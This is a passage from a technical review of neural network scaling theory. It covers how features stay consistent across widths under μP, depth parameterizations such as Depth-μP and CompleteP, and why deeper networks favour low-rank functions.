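Under μP, networks of different widths learn nearly the same features early in training, and then the narrower ones gradually fall behind. μP only ensures that features change by a similar amount at every width. Yang and Hu's infinite-width limit implies that they also change in the same way once a network is wide enough, but it doesn't give that width. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues measured it on ordinary image and language tasks in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023).

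### Comparing networks unit by unit doesn't work

The units of two networks come in no matching order, so there is no sense in comparing unit 7 of one with unit 7 of the other. Vyas and colleagues instead compared feature kernels, which average over the n units of a layer:

Φ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′),

where hᵢ(x) is the output of unit i for input x. Two networks with the same feature kernel treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The researchers also compared training losses and the scores that networks gave to the correct answer on single test examples. For transformers, they compared the matrices of attention scores too.

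In most runs, the networks saw each example only once, so memorization could not affect the comparison. Width meant the number of channels per layer in the image classifiers and the length of each token's vector in the transformers.

| Data | Network | Length of training | Width at which behaviour settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (5 million artificial images like those in CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | One pass | About 128 |
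| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavy random alterations to the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Four-layer transformer | One pass | About 4,000 |
| C4 (web text) | GPT-2 | 2.5 billion tokens | Widths agreed early but not late |

These are ordinary widths (GPT-3's is 12,288). On the first three tasks, the networks' scores on individual examples also approached the widest network's as width grew. On C4, Vyas and colleagues only had enough computing time to compare loss curves.

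Training changed the features of the CIFAR-5M classifiers, so their agreement across widths was not the trivial kind possible in lazy networks, whose features hardly move. Before training, the sums that units computed followed a bell curve. Afterwards, they followed a clearly different distribution, which was nearly the same at every width. The agreement also depended on μP. When the researchers instead trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the neural tangent parameterization, the wider ones trained more slowly and their kernels matched the labels less well.

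This agreement is limited evidence about inductive bias because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. Two networks could agree on all of them and still disagree on a digit whose colour and shape conflict. Khaddaj and colleagues found that much the same training images help classifiers of very different widths, which is further evidence of shared features but has the same limitation.

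### Narrow networks fall behind

On the harder tasks, a narrow and a wide network follow the same loss curve at first, but the narrow one later does worse. The wider the two networks are, the later their curves separate, so the width needed to behave like an infinitely wide network grows with the length of training. Today's language models train on trillions of tokens, far more than any run in the table.

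Part of the gap is random, because each network starts from different random weights and learns a slightly different function. Vyas and colleagues call this part the variance, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes most of it. The remaining gap between the averaged narrow networks and an infinitely wide one is the bias of narrower width. For example, if a single narrow network has a loss of 3.40, averaging the outputs of many such networks lowers the loss to 3.35, and a very wide network has a loss of 3.20, then the variance is 0.05 and the bias is 0.15.

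In the single-pass runs, the bias was much larger than the variance at narrow widths, and it was larger on harder tasks. One wide network beat an ensemble of narrower ones. On ImageNet, averaging more than three networks made little difference, so a bigger ensemble would not have matched the wide network. Geiger and colleagues had found that averaging worked about as well as widening, perhaps because the bias is small on their two-class tasks.

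Vyas and colleagues had no infinitely wide network to compare with, so they used the widest one they could train. In principle the differences between successive widths could keep shrinking without the loss ever settling, as the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … keep growing. They checked this by fitting

loss = C n^(−β) + D

to the late losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103. The curve fitted very closely, with β well above zero, which suggests that the loss does settle at D.

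The exponents also conflicted with the usual theory of finite-width corrections, which treats a finite network as the infinite one plus a small error proportional to 1/n, and so predicts β = 1 for every task. Vyas and colleagues found exponents that varied between tasks and differed significantly from 1. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* later estimated β at about 0.52 for transformers on Wikitext-103 and 0.77 for two-layer networks on CIFAR-10. At 0.52, doubling the width removes only about 30% of the remaining gap, compared with 50% if β were 1.

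### Where the bias comes from

Vyas and colleagues trace the bias to the eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel. In a lazy network, each eigenfunction's part of the squared error shrinks as e^(−2λt), where λ is its eigenvalue and t is training time. A narrow network could learn more slowly because its eigenvalues are smaller, or because more of the task lies along eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues. In small networks learning a quadratic function of five inputs, the eigenvalues were almost the same at every width, and the narrow networks were slower because their eigenfunctions fitted the task less well.

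A small mismatch of this kind barely affects the loss early in training but affects it a lot later. Suppose the fast eigenvalue is 1, the slow one is 0.1, and 10% of the task is slow for a wide network but 20% is slow for a narrow one. At time 0.1, the narrow network's loss is only 2% higher. At time 5, the fast part of the loss has vanished in both networks, and the narrow network's loss is twice the wide network's. Averaging doesn't help, because the average of many narrow kernels has the same mismatch.

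The researchers then took the kernels of the trained CIFAR-5M classifiers and calculated how fast each would learn the task if it stayed fixed. Again the eigenvalues agreed across widths, and the kernels of wider networks matched the task slightly better. This calculation ignores how the kernel changes during training, and strong feature learning in the small networks could reduce the effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

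Strictly speaking, if the eigenfunctions differ, so does the inductive bias. But the difference shrinks as networks widen, and the change is in how quickly a network learns the task it was given. The measurements give no evidence that wider networks' eigenfunctions favour abstract rules in particular.

### Repeating the data

Networks of different widths agree less when they train on the same examples many times. On 200,000 images from CIFAR-5M, their training losses never converged across widths, even among the widest networks, although their test losses did. On ImageNet, the loss curves for different widths of a modern convolutional network spread far apart after about five passes through the data, as the networks began to overfit.

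In the most extreme case, the researchers gave half of 50,000 images the wrong labels. Some ensembles of narrow networks then did better on test images than ensembles of wider ones. Vyas and colleagues suspect that this reversal can only happen when training repeats the same data. Fitting a wrong label requires memorizing the image, and a wider network may be better at that.

### Width helps most with the hard part of the task

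Later, *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* trained transformers up to 2,048 wide under μP and split each step's improvement in the loss among directions in every weight matrix. The 60 directions that contributed most accounted for more than half of the improvement, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks, especially late in training.

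The same paper applied this split to single images from CIFAR-10. Networks learned easy images, such as plain pictures of aeroplanes, almost entirely through the leading directions, but used the other directions as well for hard images. The lists of the hardest images differed more across widths than the lists of the easiest. They also differed more between two random starts at the same width, so some of the difference across widths comes from the variance already described. With the Muon optimizer, only about ten directions behaved alike across widths, so the result depends on how the network is trained.

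Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, found something similar using the tangent kernel. They tracked the quantity

Σₖ γₖ² pₖ,

where pₖ is an eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues and γₖ² is the share of the current error that lies along its eigenfunction. If all the error lies along an eigenfunction with half of the total, the quantity is 0.5, and if it all lies along one with a thousandth, the quantity is 0.001. In language models and image models it fell during training, as networks finished the strong patterns and moved on to weak ones. It levelled off in small models and kept falling in larger ones. The ordering by size survived under μP in a test on image classification, so a difference in richness doesn't explain it.

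Nikolaou and colleagues ask whether the weak patterns correspond to more abstract structure but do not answer the question. The patterns could equally be rare words or fine visual texture.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues suggest that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinitely large ones. Similarly, a simulation of heat flowing along a metal bar divides the bar into short pieces, and using more pieces brings it closer to the true flow. They call this idea the Discretization Hypothesis and say that much theoretical work already assumes it, although nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. On this view, finite size saves computation and data but typically makes performance worse. Showing that finite size has a general benefit that can't be obtained any other way would refute the hypothesis.

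The wrongly labelled images don't do that. Narrow ensembles did better there, but stopping a wide network's training early might well have worked too. Sobotka and colleagues' invented creatures are more interesting because smaller models generalized better along the family tree. But more pretraining also improved generalization, so using a smaller model was not the only way to get the benefit.

A more practical worry is that results can agree across several widths and still not hold for wider networks. In one artificial task in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, the best learning rate for a two-layer μP network jumped at a width of 8,192. An experimenter who had stopped at 4,000 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the infinite-width limit.

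### Late features can look like a new preference

If the Discretization Hypothesis is right, widening a network under μP should keep it on the same training trajectory for longer, without changing what it tends to learn.

It can be hard to tell whether width changes which features a network prefers or only how fast it learns them. Suppose 5% of the coloured digits in the training set have the wrong colour, so that learning shape still lowers the loss. Suppose also that every network learns colour first and shape second, but a wide network learns shape by step 10,000 and a narrow one takes 30,000 steps. If both are tested at step 10,000 on digits with swapped colours, the wide network will classify by shape and the narrow one by colour, as if width had changed the preference. Comparing them at the same training loss, instead of the same step, would show that they learn the same features in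 the same order at different speeds. If they still used different rules at the same loss, width would have changed the preference itself.

The narrow network might also never learn the same features. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret the levelling off in small models as a limit on capacity. If they are right, the small model has a restriction bias, as defined in the first section, but longer training could still prove them wrong.

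This account predicts that width makes no difference when colour is perfectly reliable. Wolnitza and Dellen's dot-and-symbol networks behaved this way, but they were tiny and did not use μP, so they provide only weak support for the account.

The results with invented creatures fit the account badly. If a larger model were just further along the same course, making a model larger should have had the same effect as pretraining it for longer, but it had the opposite effect. However, the larger models were deeper as well as wider, and there were so few invented facts that they must have recurred often. Vyas and colleagues also saw networks of different widths diverge when data was repeated.

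### When data and width grow together

Vyas and colleagues warn that their result holds the length of training fixed while width grows. Developers usually increase both, and the order in which two quantities go to infinity can matter. For example, a network can fit every training example exactly if the number of weights goes to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, but not if the reverse happens. When both grow, the outcome depends on their ratio, so theorists take a joint limit that holds the ratio fixed. Simon and colleagues note that a limit of infinite size with fixed data can't reproduce the steady improvement with size seen in real models.

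A formula for the loss makes the difference concrete. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, describe the loss of a model with p weights after t training tokens, leaving out constant factors, as

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν).

Here L₀ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the exponents μ and ν depend on the task. If only p grows, the last term vanishes and the model approaches the infinite-width limit. But a given amount of computation is best used when μt^(−μ) equals νp^(−ν). The last term, which comes from the model's finite size, then makes up μ/(μ + ν) of the loss above L₀, however large the model becomes. This share is half if the exponents are equal.

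Loss curves in this regime can still have the same shape across widths. Qiu and colleagues trained three-block transformers of about 10 million to 80 million weights under μP. The architectures differed only in width, and wider models got more data. When they divided each model's removable loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed, the curves for all sizes coincided. In a separate test on plain networks, they used one learning rate for all widths instead of μP, and the curves no longer matched, even between small networks with almost identical final losses.

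Networks with matching loss curves can still learn different features, though. Halfway through training, a large model and a small one have made the same relative progress, but the large model's loss is lower, and it may already have learned patterns that the small one never will. If networks tend to learn abstract features late, larger models would come to rely on them more without any change in what a network of a given width prefers.

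Proofs that let training time grow with width cover much slower growth than this. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a linear network with one trainable matrix and a fixed dataset. It proves that a learning rate tuned at one width remains good enough at larger widths if the number of steps grows more slowly than √n, where n is the width. Quadrupling the width then allows less than twice as many steps. The number of weights in a wide network grows roughly as n², so keeping tokens proportional to weights would require about sixteen times as many tokens. The √n condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) makes the same general point that stable updates do not guarantee that the best settings stay the same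 when steps far outnumber units.

Depth can also make the infinite-width approximation less accurate. In plain feedforward networks, finite-width errors build up from layer to layer, and *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) notes that they stop being negligible once depth grows in proportion to width.

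## What must change for training to stay alike across depths?

Under μP, widening a network doesn't change how much its features move in training, but μP has no rule for adding layers. Most deep networks need one because they are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running total. Adding blocks therefore enlarges both the total and the amount by which a training step changes it. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) shows that, without a correction for depth, the activity of residual networks diverged as depth grew at a fixed learning rate, so a learning rate tuned on a shallow network failed on a deep one.

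The usual remedy is to multiply each block's output by a factor that shrinks with depth:

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + L^(−α) F_ℓ(x_{ℓ−1}).

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, the running total after block ℓ; F_ℓ is the function the block computes; and L is the number of blocks. The exponent α is different from the output multiplier α in earlier sections. Setting α = 0 gives an ordinary residual network.

### Random outputs and aligned changes

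With 64 blocks, the multiplier is 1/8 at α = 0.5 and 1/64 at α = 1. Each value suits one of the two kinds of sum in the derivation of μP.

The blocks' random starting outputs mostly cancel, while the changes that training makes to them mostly line up. If each has size 1, the sums are:

| Multiplier | Sum of 64 random outputs | Sum of 64 aligned changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (α = 0) | 8 | 64 |
| 1/8 (α = 0.5) | 1 | 8 |
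| 1/64 (α = 1) | 1/8 | 1 |

At α = 0.5, the aligned changes still grow with depth unless the weights also change less. If each weight's change shrinks by a further factor of 8, the aligned changes add up to 1 again. In general, weight changes should be proportional to L^(α−1), which means no reduction at α = 1. With Adam, this requires scaling the learning rate by the same factor. With SGD at α = 0.5, the learning rate can stay the same because the multiplier already shrinks the gradients.

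Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023) worked out in *Tensor Programs VI* what happens at other settings as depth goes to infinity. If α is below 0.5, the residual stream explodes before training starts. If α is above 1, the weight changes have to grow with depth, and the sums inside the hidden units explode during training. Between 0.5 and 1, training is stable and the network learns features, so stability alone doesn't determine which α to use.

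### Depth-μP and feature diversity

Yang and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because of feature diversity, meaning how much the residual stream differs between nearby blocks. They named the resulting parameterization Depth-μP.

At α = 0.5, the random outputs never average out, so the residual stream moves through the blocks like a random walk. The difference between two points a fraction ε of the network's depth apart then grows as √ε. At larger α, the randomness fades as blocks are added, the stream follows a smooth path, and the difference is proportional to ε. For points 1% of the depth apart, √ε is 0.1 and ε is 0.01. Yang and colleagues call the smooth limit redundant because neighbouring blocks do almost the same thing, which wastes weights.

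They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with networks of 8 to 1,024 single-layer blocks. Under Depth-μP, the best learning rate barely changed beyond 64 blocks, and deeper networks reached lower training losses. At α = 1, the best learning rate rose with depth and the losses were worse. Without any multiplier, the deepest networks did worse than shallower ones even at their own best learning rates.

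The activation function also affects diversity. In their theory, replacing max(0, ·) with the absolute value makes neighbouring blocks differ the most, and the swap did improve training a great deal. In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) later proved, under some technical assumptions, that networks with one-layer blocks keep learning features in the α = 0.5 limit, and that the error from using a finite number of blocks shrinks as 1/L.

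### Laziness within a block

Transformer blocks contain more than one layer of weights, and here Depth-μP runs into trouble. Suppose a block computes W₂W₁x, and training changes the two weights by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂. The block's output then changes by

(W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁)x.

The first two terms are linear in the changes. The last is a product, and it measures how far the two layers have changed in concert. If both weights start at 1 and change by L^(α−1), the terms have these sizes:

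| Blocks | α | Change in each weight | Linear terms | Product term | Product as a share of linear terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 6% |
| 4,096 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.0002 | 0.8% |
| Any number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

At α = 0.5, then, each block becomes nearly linear in its own weights as the network gets deeper. Each block approaches the lazy regime, but the network as a whole does not, because changes in one block still multiply changes in another.

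Yang and colleagues found this flaw in their own method. Networks with two-layer blocks did worse than networks with one-layer blocks and the same number of weights, though longer training sometimes closed the gap. The best settings also shifted with depth, which fits the arithmetic above. With 2 blocks, doubling the learning rate made little difference if they also cut the multiplier to a quarter, as expected if the two changes multiply. With 1,024 blocks, they only had to cut the multiplier to a half, as expected if the changes add.

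They argued that no choice of multiplier and learning rates could preserve both diversity and the product term in such blocks. They also tried transformers, where learning rates proportional to 1/√L looked right at the end of a run of about 4 billion tokens but not halfway through. They warned that the rule was probably brittle.

### CompleteP

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, gave up diversity to keep the product term. They call a layer lazy with respect to a set of weights if, as width and depth grow, updating those weights changes the layer's output by as much as a linear approximation predicts. A network has complete feature learning if neither its output nor any hidden layer is lazy with respect to any set of weights. Only α = 1 meets this condition, because at any smaller value the product term fades with depth. They named the α = 1 parameterization CompleteP.

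They first trained transformers of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. CompleteP was the only one of the four parameterizations they compared under which the best learning rate and the best scale of starting weights stayed put. They then trained larger models on 20 tokens per weight. The biggest had about 1.5 billion weights, leaving out the embeddings, and came in several shapes. These are the results for the best shape and the deepest one:

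| Parameterization | Loss, 32 layers of width 1,984 | Compute saved against μP | Loss, 179 layers of width 832 | Compute saved against μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP, no depth rule | 2.302 | – | 2.386 | – |
| α = 0.5 | 2.326 | −19.6% | 2.417 | −23.7% |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 11.8% | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The rule with α = 0.5 did worse than no depth rule. Dey and colleagues estimated the savings from a curve of loss against compute, which they fitted to only three model sizes, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking.

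The same runs also compared transformers of different shapes. Many developers make width about 100 times depth, following a 2020 study that used the standard parameterization and so put deep models at a disadvantage. At their largest model size, Dey and colleagues found that the best ratio of width to depth was about 60 with both μP and CompleteP. But models could be made deeper with CompleteP, which kept the loss within 1% of the best down to a ratio of 11.8, compared with 38.7 for μP.

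### Why the two groups disagreed

Yang and colleagues found that the best learning rate drifted with depth at α = 1, while Dey and colleagues found that it stayed stable. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) attributes the difference to the number of layers in each block. A one-layer block has no product term to preserve, so α = 0.5 suits it, but blocks of two or more layers need the stricter rule. In the paper's tests on GPT-2-style transformers, the best learning rate stayed stable under CompleteP-style scaling and shifted under Depth-μP-style scaling.

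Other work mostly supports α = 1 for transformers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that a 1/L multiplier worked with every optimizer tested. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) extends CompleteP to Scion, an optimizer that fixes the norm of each update, and reports transfer across depth in language and vision transformers.

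*Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) compared three ways of scaling the residual branches, using its own optimizer, and found the same best learning rate for all three. Learning-rate transfer is therefore weak evidence that models of different depths learn in the same way, as it is for models of different widths.

### Can a network keep both?

Simon and colleagues note that the two limits lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and they consider it unclear which limit is more important to study. Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, question whether anyone has to choose. In a transformer, part of each block reads the residual stream, computes a layer of hidden units, and writes the result back. Zhou and Bordelon show that with α = 1, the randomness that survives in the stream depends on the ratio

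residual width / (hidden width × depth).

Designers usually make the hidden layer four times as wide as the stream, so the ratio is 1/(4L) and shrinks toward zero as blocks are added. But a designer who quadruples the depth could keep the ratio unchanged by making the stream eight times as wide and the hidden layers only twice as wide. Quadrupling the depth and both widths would need the same number of block weights (64 times the original number) but would cut the ratio to a quarter.

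Their other recipe, Half Copy, keeps the conventional shape. It initializes small groups of hidden units with identical incoming weights and partly correlated outgoing weights, so the units' random contributions cancel less. On CIFAR-10 and a small Shakespeare dataset, Zhou and Bordelon estimate that the fixed-ratio recipe matched the training loss of the smooth-limit recipe with 20% fewer weights, and that Half Copy matched it with 40% fewer. Lower training loss is some evidence that diversity is useful.

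Neither limit alone is a good description of the GPT-2 models they measured. Before training, the squared size of the blocks' random contributions was about a hundred times that of the input embedding, so these models start far from the smooth limit. After training, the residual stream had moved further than independent contributions of the same sizes would have moved it, so the blocks had also learned to move it in common directions.

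None of this determines how deep a network should be. In one scan on the Shakespeare data, merging all the blocks into a single wide one gave the lowest training loss for a given number of weights, but for GPT-2, 12 or 24 blocks did much better than one. Zhou and Bordelon say they lack even a reliable intuition for when depth should beat width.

### Equal size, different bias

The choice of α can decide which solution training selects, even between networks with the same architecture, data and starting weights. The diagonal network of Woodworth and colleagues gives a simple case. Put L copies of it side by side as blocks, let each read the original input, and add their outputs with the multiplier L^(−α). Every weight starts at 0.1, and the network again has to satisfy 2b₁ + b₂ = 1. Their formula then gives these values of (b₁, b₂):

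| Blocks | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.47, 0.07) | (0.47, 0.07) |
| 64 | (0.42, 0.15) | (0.47, 0.07) |
| 4,096 | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.47, 0.07) |

With 4,096 blocks, the second input supplies 20% of the output under one rule and 7% under the other. At α = 0.5, adding blocks pushes training toward the lazy solution, just as widening this network did. Real blocks also take one another's outputs as input, which this example leaves out. The example shows that the scaling rule can change the bias, but not whether a transformer would move toward abstract features or away from them. The transformer experiments don't show this either, since they compare only losses and benchmark scores.

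Comparing shallow and deep models therefore has the same weakness as comparing narrow and wide ones. Going from 8 blocks to 128 at α = 0.5 makes the product term four times smaller relative to the linear terms, so the deeper model's blocks are lazier. With no multiplier, the deeper model may have the wrong learning rate. If the deeper model relies more on sentence structure than the shallow one, the extra layers are only one possible cause.

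## Why would extra layers favour low-rank functions?

Depth can also change what a network learns in ways other than through the scaling rule. Each separate direction in a signal takes up some weight in every layer it passes through, so a network with many layers can use less weight by carrying fewer directions. Theorists call this a bias toward low rank. Experiments have found such a bias, but it has several possible causes, and it doesn't clearly favour abstract features.

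### Rank and effective rank

A matrix maps certain input directions to output directions, stretching or shrinking each one. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on, and its rank is the number that are not zero. A matrix with singular values (1, 1) keeps two directions and has rank 2, while one with (2, 0) discards one of them and has rank 1.

In trained networks, hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so researchers often use the effective rank:

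effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

This gives 2 for (1, 1), 1 for (2, 0) and about 1.4 for (1.8, 0.2), where the second direction is present but weak.

### Why depth makes a second direction expensive

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, which is the same as multiplying it once by their product. Many sets of weights give the same product, and weight decay favours the set with the smallest sum of squares.

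With one unit per layer, the weights are L numbers that have to multiply to s. Their sum of squares is smallest when they all have the same size, s^(1/L), and the total is then L·s^(2/L). A wider network can give each singular value its own chain of weights, for a total of

cost = L · Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L).

No other arrangement is cheaper, according to a 2021 result that Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, builds on. (Jacot also helped to introduce the neural tangent kernel.) Suppose that a matrix with singular values (1, 1) and one with (2, 0) both fit the training data:

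| Layers | Cost of (1, 1) | Cost of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 101.4 |

A single layer favours two moderate directions over one strong direction, two layers favour neither, and deeper networks favour the one strong direction. With more layers, each layer needs to amplify a direction less to make it strong. Ten layers, for example, can double a signal if each multiplies it by about 1.07. But every layer still has to carry every direction, and each direction adds about 1 to that layer's sum of squared weights. The total across all layers, divided by the number of layers, therefore approaches the rank as depth grows.

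This result depends on the layers being fully connected. Jacot notes that in a diagonal network, where no layer mixes the inputs, the same formula applies to the weights of the individual inputs. Extra depth then favours using few inputs instead of few directions.

### Jacot's rank for nonlinear functions

Jacot extended the argument to networks with the max(0, ·) step. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest number k for which f(x) = h(g(x)), where g outputs only k numbers. Both g and h must be continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces, but they can be complicated. Bottleneck rank is therefore a looser notion than the rank in the first section, which counted weighted sums of the inputs.

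A very deep network can represent such a function by computing g in its first few layers and h in its last few. The layers in between copy k numbers forward, and each adds about k to the sum of squared parameters. Jacot proved that, in the limit of infinite depth, the smallest possible sum divided by L lies between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which small changes to an input can move the output. The two ranks are equal for many functions. Once the layers are wide enough, extra width doesn't change these bounds.

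In one test, Jacot trained a 13-layer network on 500 examples of a rank-4 function with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The middle layers carried information along about four directions, and their nonlinear steps changed almost nothing, as expected of layers that only copy their input.

In very deep networks, the preference for low rank can go too far. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set if g gives each training input its own point on a line and h maps those points to the right outputs. The function then has to pass through all the training outputs along a single path, like a travelling salesman visiting every town. More examples make the path longer and the function steeper, which takes more weight. If the true function has rank k and there are N examples, the rank-1 function costs at least about

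N^((2/L)(1 − 1/k))

per layer, leaving out constants, while the true function costs about k. With k = 2 and 10,000 examples, the true function is cheaper up to about 13 layers. With 100 million examples, it is cheaper up to about 26. The omitted constants could change these depths a lot, but the pattern is that squaring the number of examples doubles the depth limit.

Networks that are too shallow may overestimate the rank, so Jacot expects a network to recover the true rank only within a range of depths, which widens with more data. However, this analysis concerns the best possible weights. In Jacot's experiments, gradient descent never underestimated the rank, even in very deep networks, probably because it stopped at other local minima.

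### Skip connections weaken the effect

In a residual network, a block that outputs zero passes its input on unchanged. Copying is then free, which seems to rule out this argument for transformers. But Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, shows that some of the bias survives because residual networks also have input and output matrices. A network can save weight by making those matrices small and amplifying the signal in its blocks, and each direction needs its own amplification. In an infinitely deep linear residual network with two-layer blocks, a singular value s costs

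s if s ≤ λ, and λ(1 + log(s/λ)) if s > λ,

where λ is the penalty on block weights relative to the penalty on input and output weights. Ordinary weight decay penalizes all weights equally, so λ = 1. Then (1, 1) costs 2 and (2, 0) costs 1.69, a much smaller difference than in a deep network without skip connections. At λ = 0.01 the costs are 0.112 and 0.063, and at any λ of 2 or more they are equal.

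The depth multipliers from the previous section also affect this. Multiplying each block's output by 1/L, as CompleteP does, has the same effect as multiplying λ by L in this formula. If the weight decay stayed the same, a deep linear network with that multiplier would have no preference between (1, 1) and (2, 0).

### Weight decay, small starting weights and random networks

Discussions of low-rank bias often merge three causes that lead to different predictions. The weight sizes discussed above matter only if something in training favours small weights, and weight decay is the most obvious candidate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites several works that link weight decay to low rank in idealized settings.

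*Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general argument for plain nonlinear networks. When training settles, weight decay on each matrix exactly balances the gradient of the loss. Each example contributes a gradient of rank 1. If an early layer has merged all the examples in each of K clusters into a single point, the gradients for later layers have rank at most K, and so do their weights. If the merging is incomplete, a weight matrix's distance from rank K is at most a constant times the remaining variation within the clusters, divided by the strength of the weight decay. Because the number of clusters sets the limit on rank, this argument gives no reason for the rank to keep falling as layers are added.

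Small starting weights can lower the rank even without a penalty on large weights. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues learned strong patterns first, and extra layers strengthen this tendency. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) derives the effect for classifiers. Early in training, when the data affect every direction equally, a singular value a of a product of m matrices grows at a relative rate of about a^(1 − 2/m). With two matrices, all directions grow at roughly the same relative rate. With ten, a direction that starts twice as strong as another grows at about 1.7 times the relative rate, so the gap widens. In their simulations, larger starting weights gave higher final ranks because training spent less time in this phase.

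The bias of deeper networks toward low-rank functions is not just weight decay in another form. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) cites a proof that the implicit bias of gradient descent in deep matrix factorization does not reduce to minimizing a norm.

Random deep networks can also have low rank before any training. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) drew 4,096 random networks at each of several depths and measured the effective rank of the matrix of similarities between each network's features for 256 random inputs. Deeper networks had lower effective ranks, with or without nonlinear steps. Each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many such matrices compounds the differences. Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger share of possible weight settings gives low-rank features in deep networks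 than in shallow ones, so almost any search method is likely to find such a setting.

To test this, they fitted linear networks with six methods, including gradient descent, an evolutionary search, and a random search that kept the best of 100,000 random networks. Deeper networks had lower ranks under every method. The random search is the most informative because it has no training path, but it was the only method that did not fit the training data completely. In another test, they gave shallow networks the same low-rank starting distribution as a 32-layer network. The shallow networks still ended with higher ranks, so a low starting rank can't be the whole explanation.

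This cause may be weaker in networks that people use in practice. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* shows that the rank of a random network's features falls quickly with depth, but that batch normalization prevents this. Batch normalization is a common step that rescales each unit's outputs across a batch of examples. A preference that exists before training also may not help, and a later section describes guess-and-check experiments in which extra depth did harm.

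### Adding depth without adding capacity

Extra nonlinear layers let a network represent more functions, so they can change its restriction bias as well as its preference bias. Huh and colleagues avoided this by replacing single layers with several linear layers in a row, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. In a small image classifier, replacing each layer with four raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.0% to 63.5%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the gain shrank from 1.8 percentage points for an 8-layer network to 0.4 for an 18-layer one. Networks that started with 34 or more layers did worse after being expanded.

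The accuracy gains from extra linear layers may not come from low rank. Replacing each layer with just two linear ones raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 4.2 points, but a direct penalty on effective rank raised it by only 0.2. Extra linear layers also change the path of gradient descent, which could account for much of the improvement.

### Low-rank alternatives to neural collapse

Classifiers that are trained after they already fit their data often reach a state called neural collapse. The last layer's features for all training images of a class merge into one point, and the points for different classes spread out until every pair is separated by the widest angle that all pairs can share. For K classes, this arrangement has rank K − 1, or K in some models without constant terms.

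Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, proved that such an arrangement does not always minimise the total loss under weight decay. Their model treats the features that enter the last few layers as free variables. With at least three layers and ten classes, or four layers and six classes, a different arrangement has a lower loss. For ten classes, its middle layers use only five directions, which form exactly ten pairs, and assign a different pair to each class. Images of the same class still merge into one point.

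They also trained an image classifier with five extra layers on top and strong weight decay. The class averages in the third of those layers had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on handwritten digits, compared with 10 under neural collapse.

Garrod and colleagues showed that depth can have this effect without weight decay. The usual classification loss keeps falling as a correct network's outputs grow, so it rewards arrangements that produce large outputs from a given amount of weight. Compared with neural collapse, an arrangement that uses r directions equally produces outputs larger by a factor of

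((K − 1)/r)^(L/2),

where L counts the weight matrices after the free features. With ten classes, three directions and four matrices, the factor is nine. In the limit of infinite depth, and under some symmetry assumptions, the best arrangement places the classes evenly around a circle. Ten classes are then 36° apart, compared with about 96° under neural collapse. The network becomes more confident but separates the classes less well.

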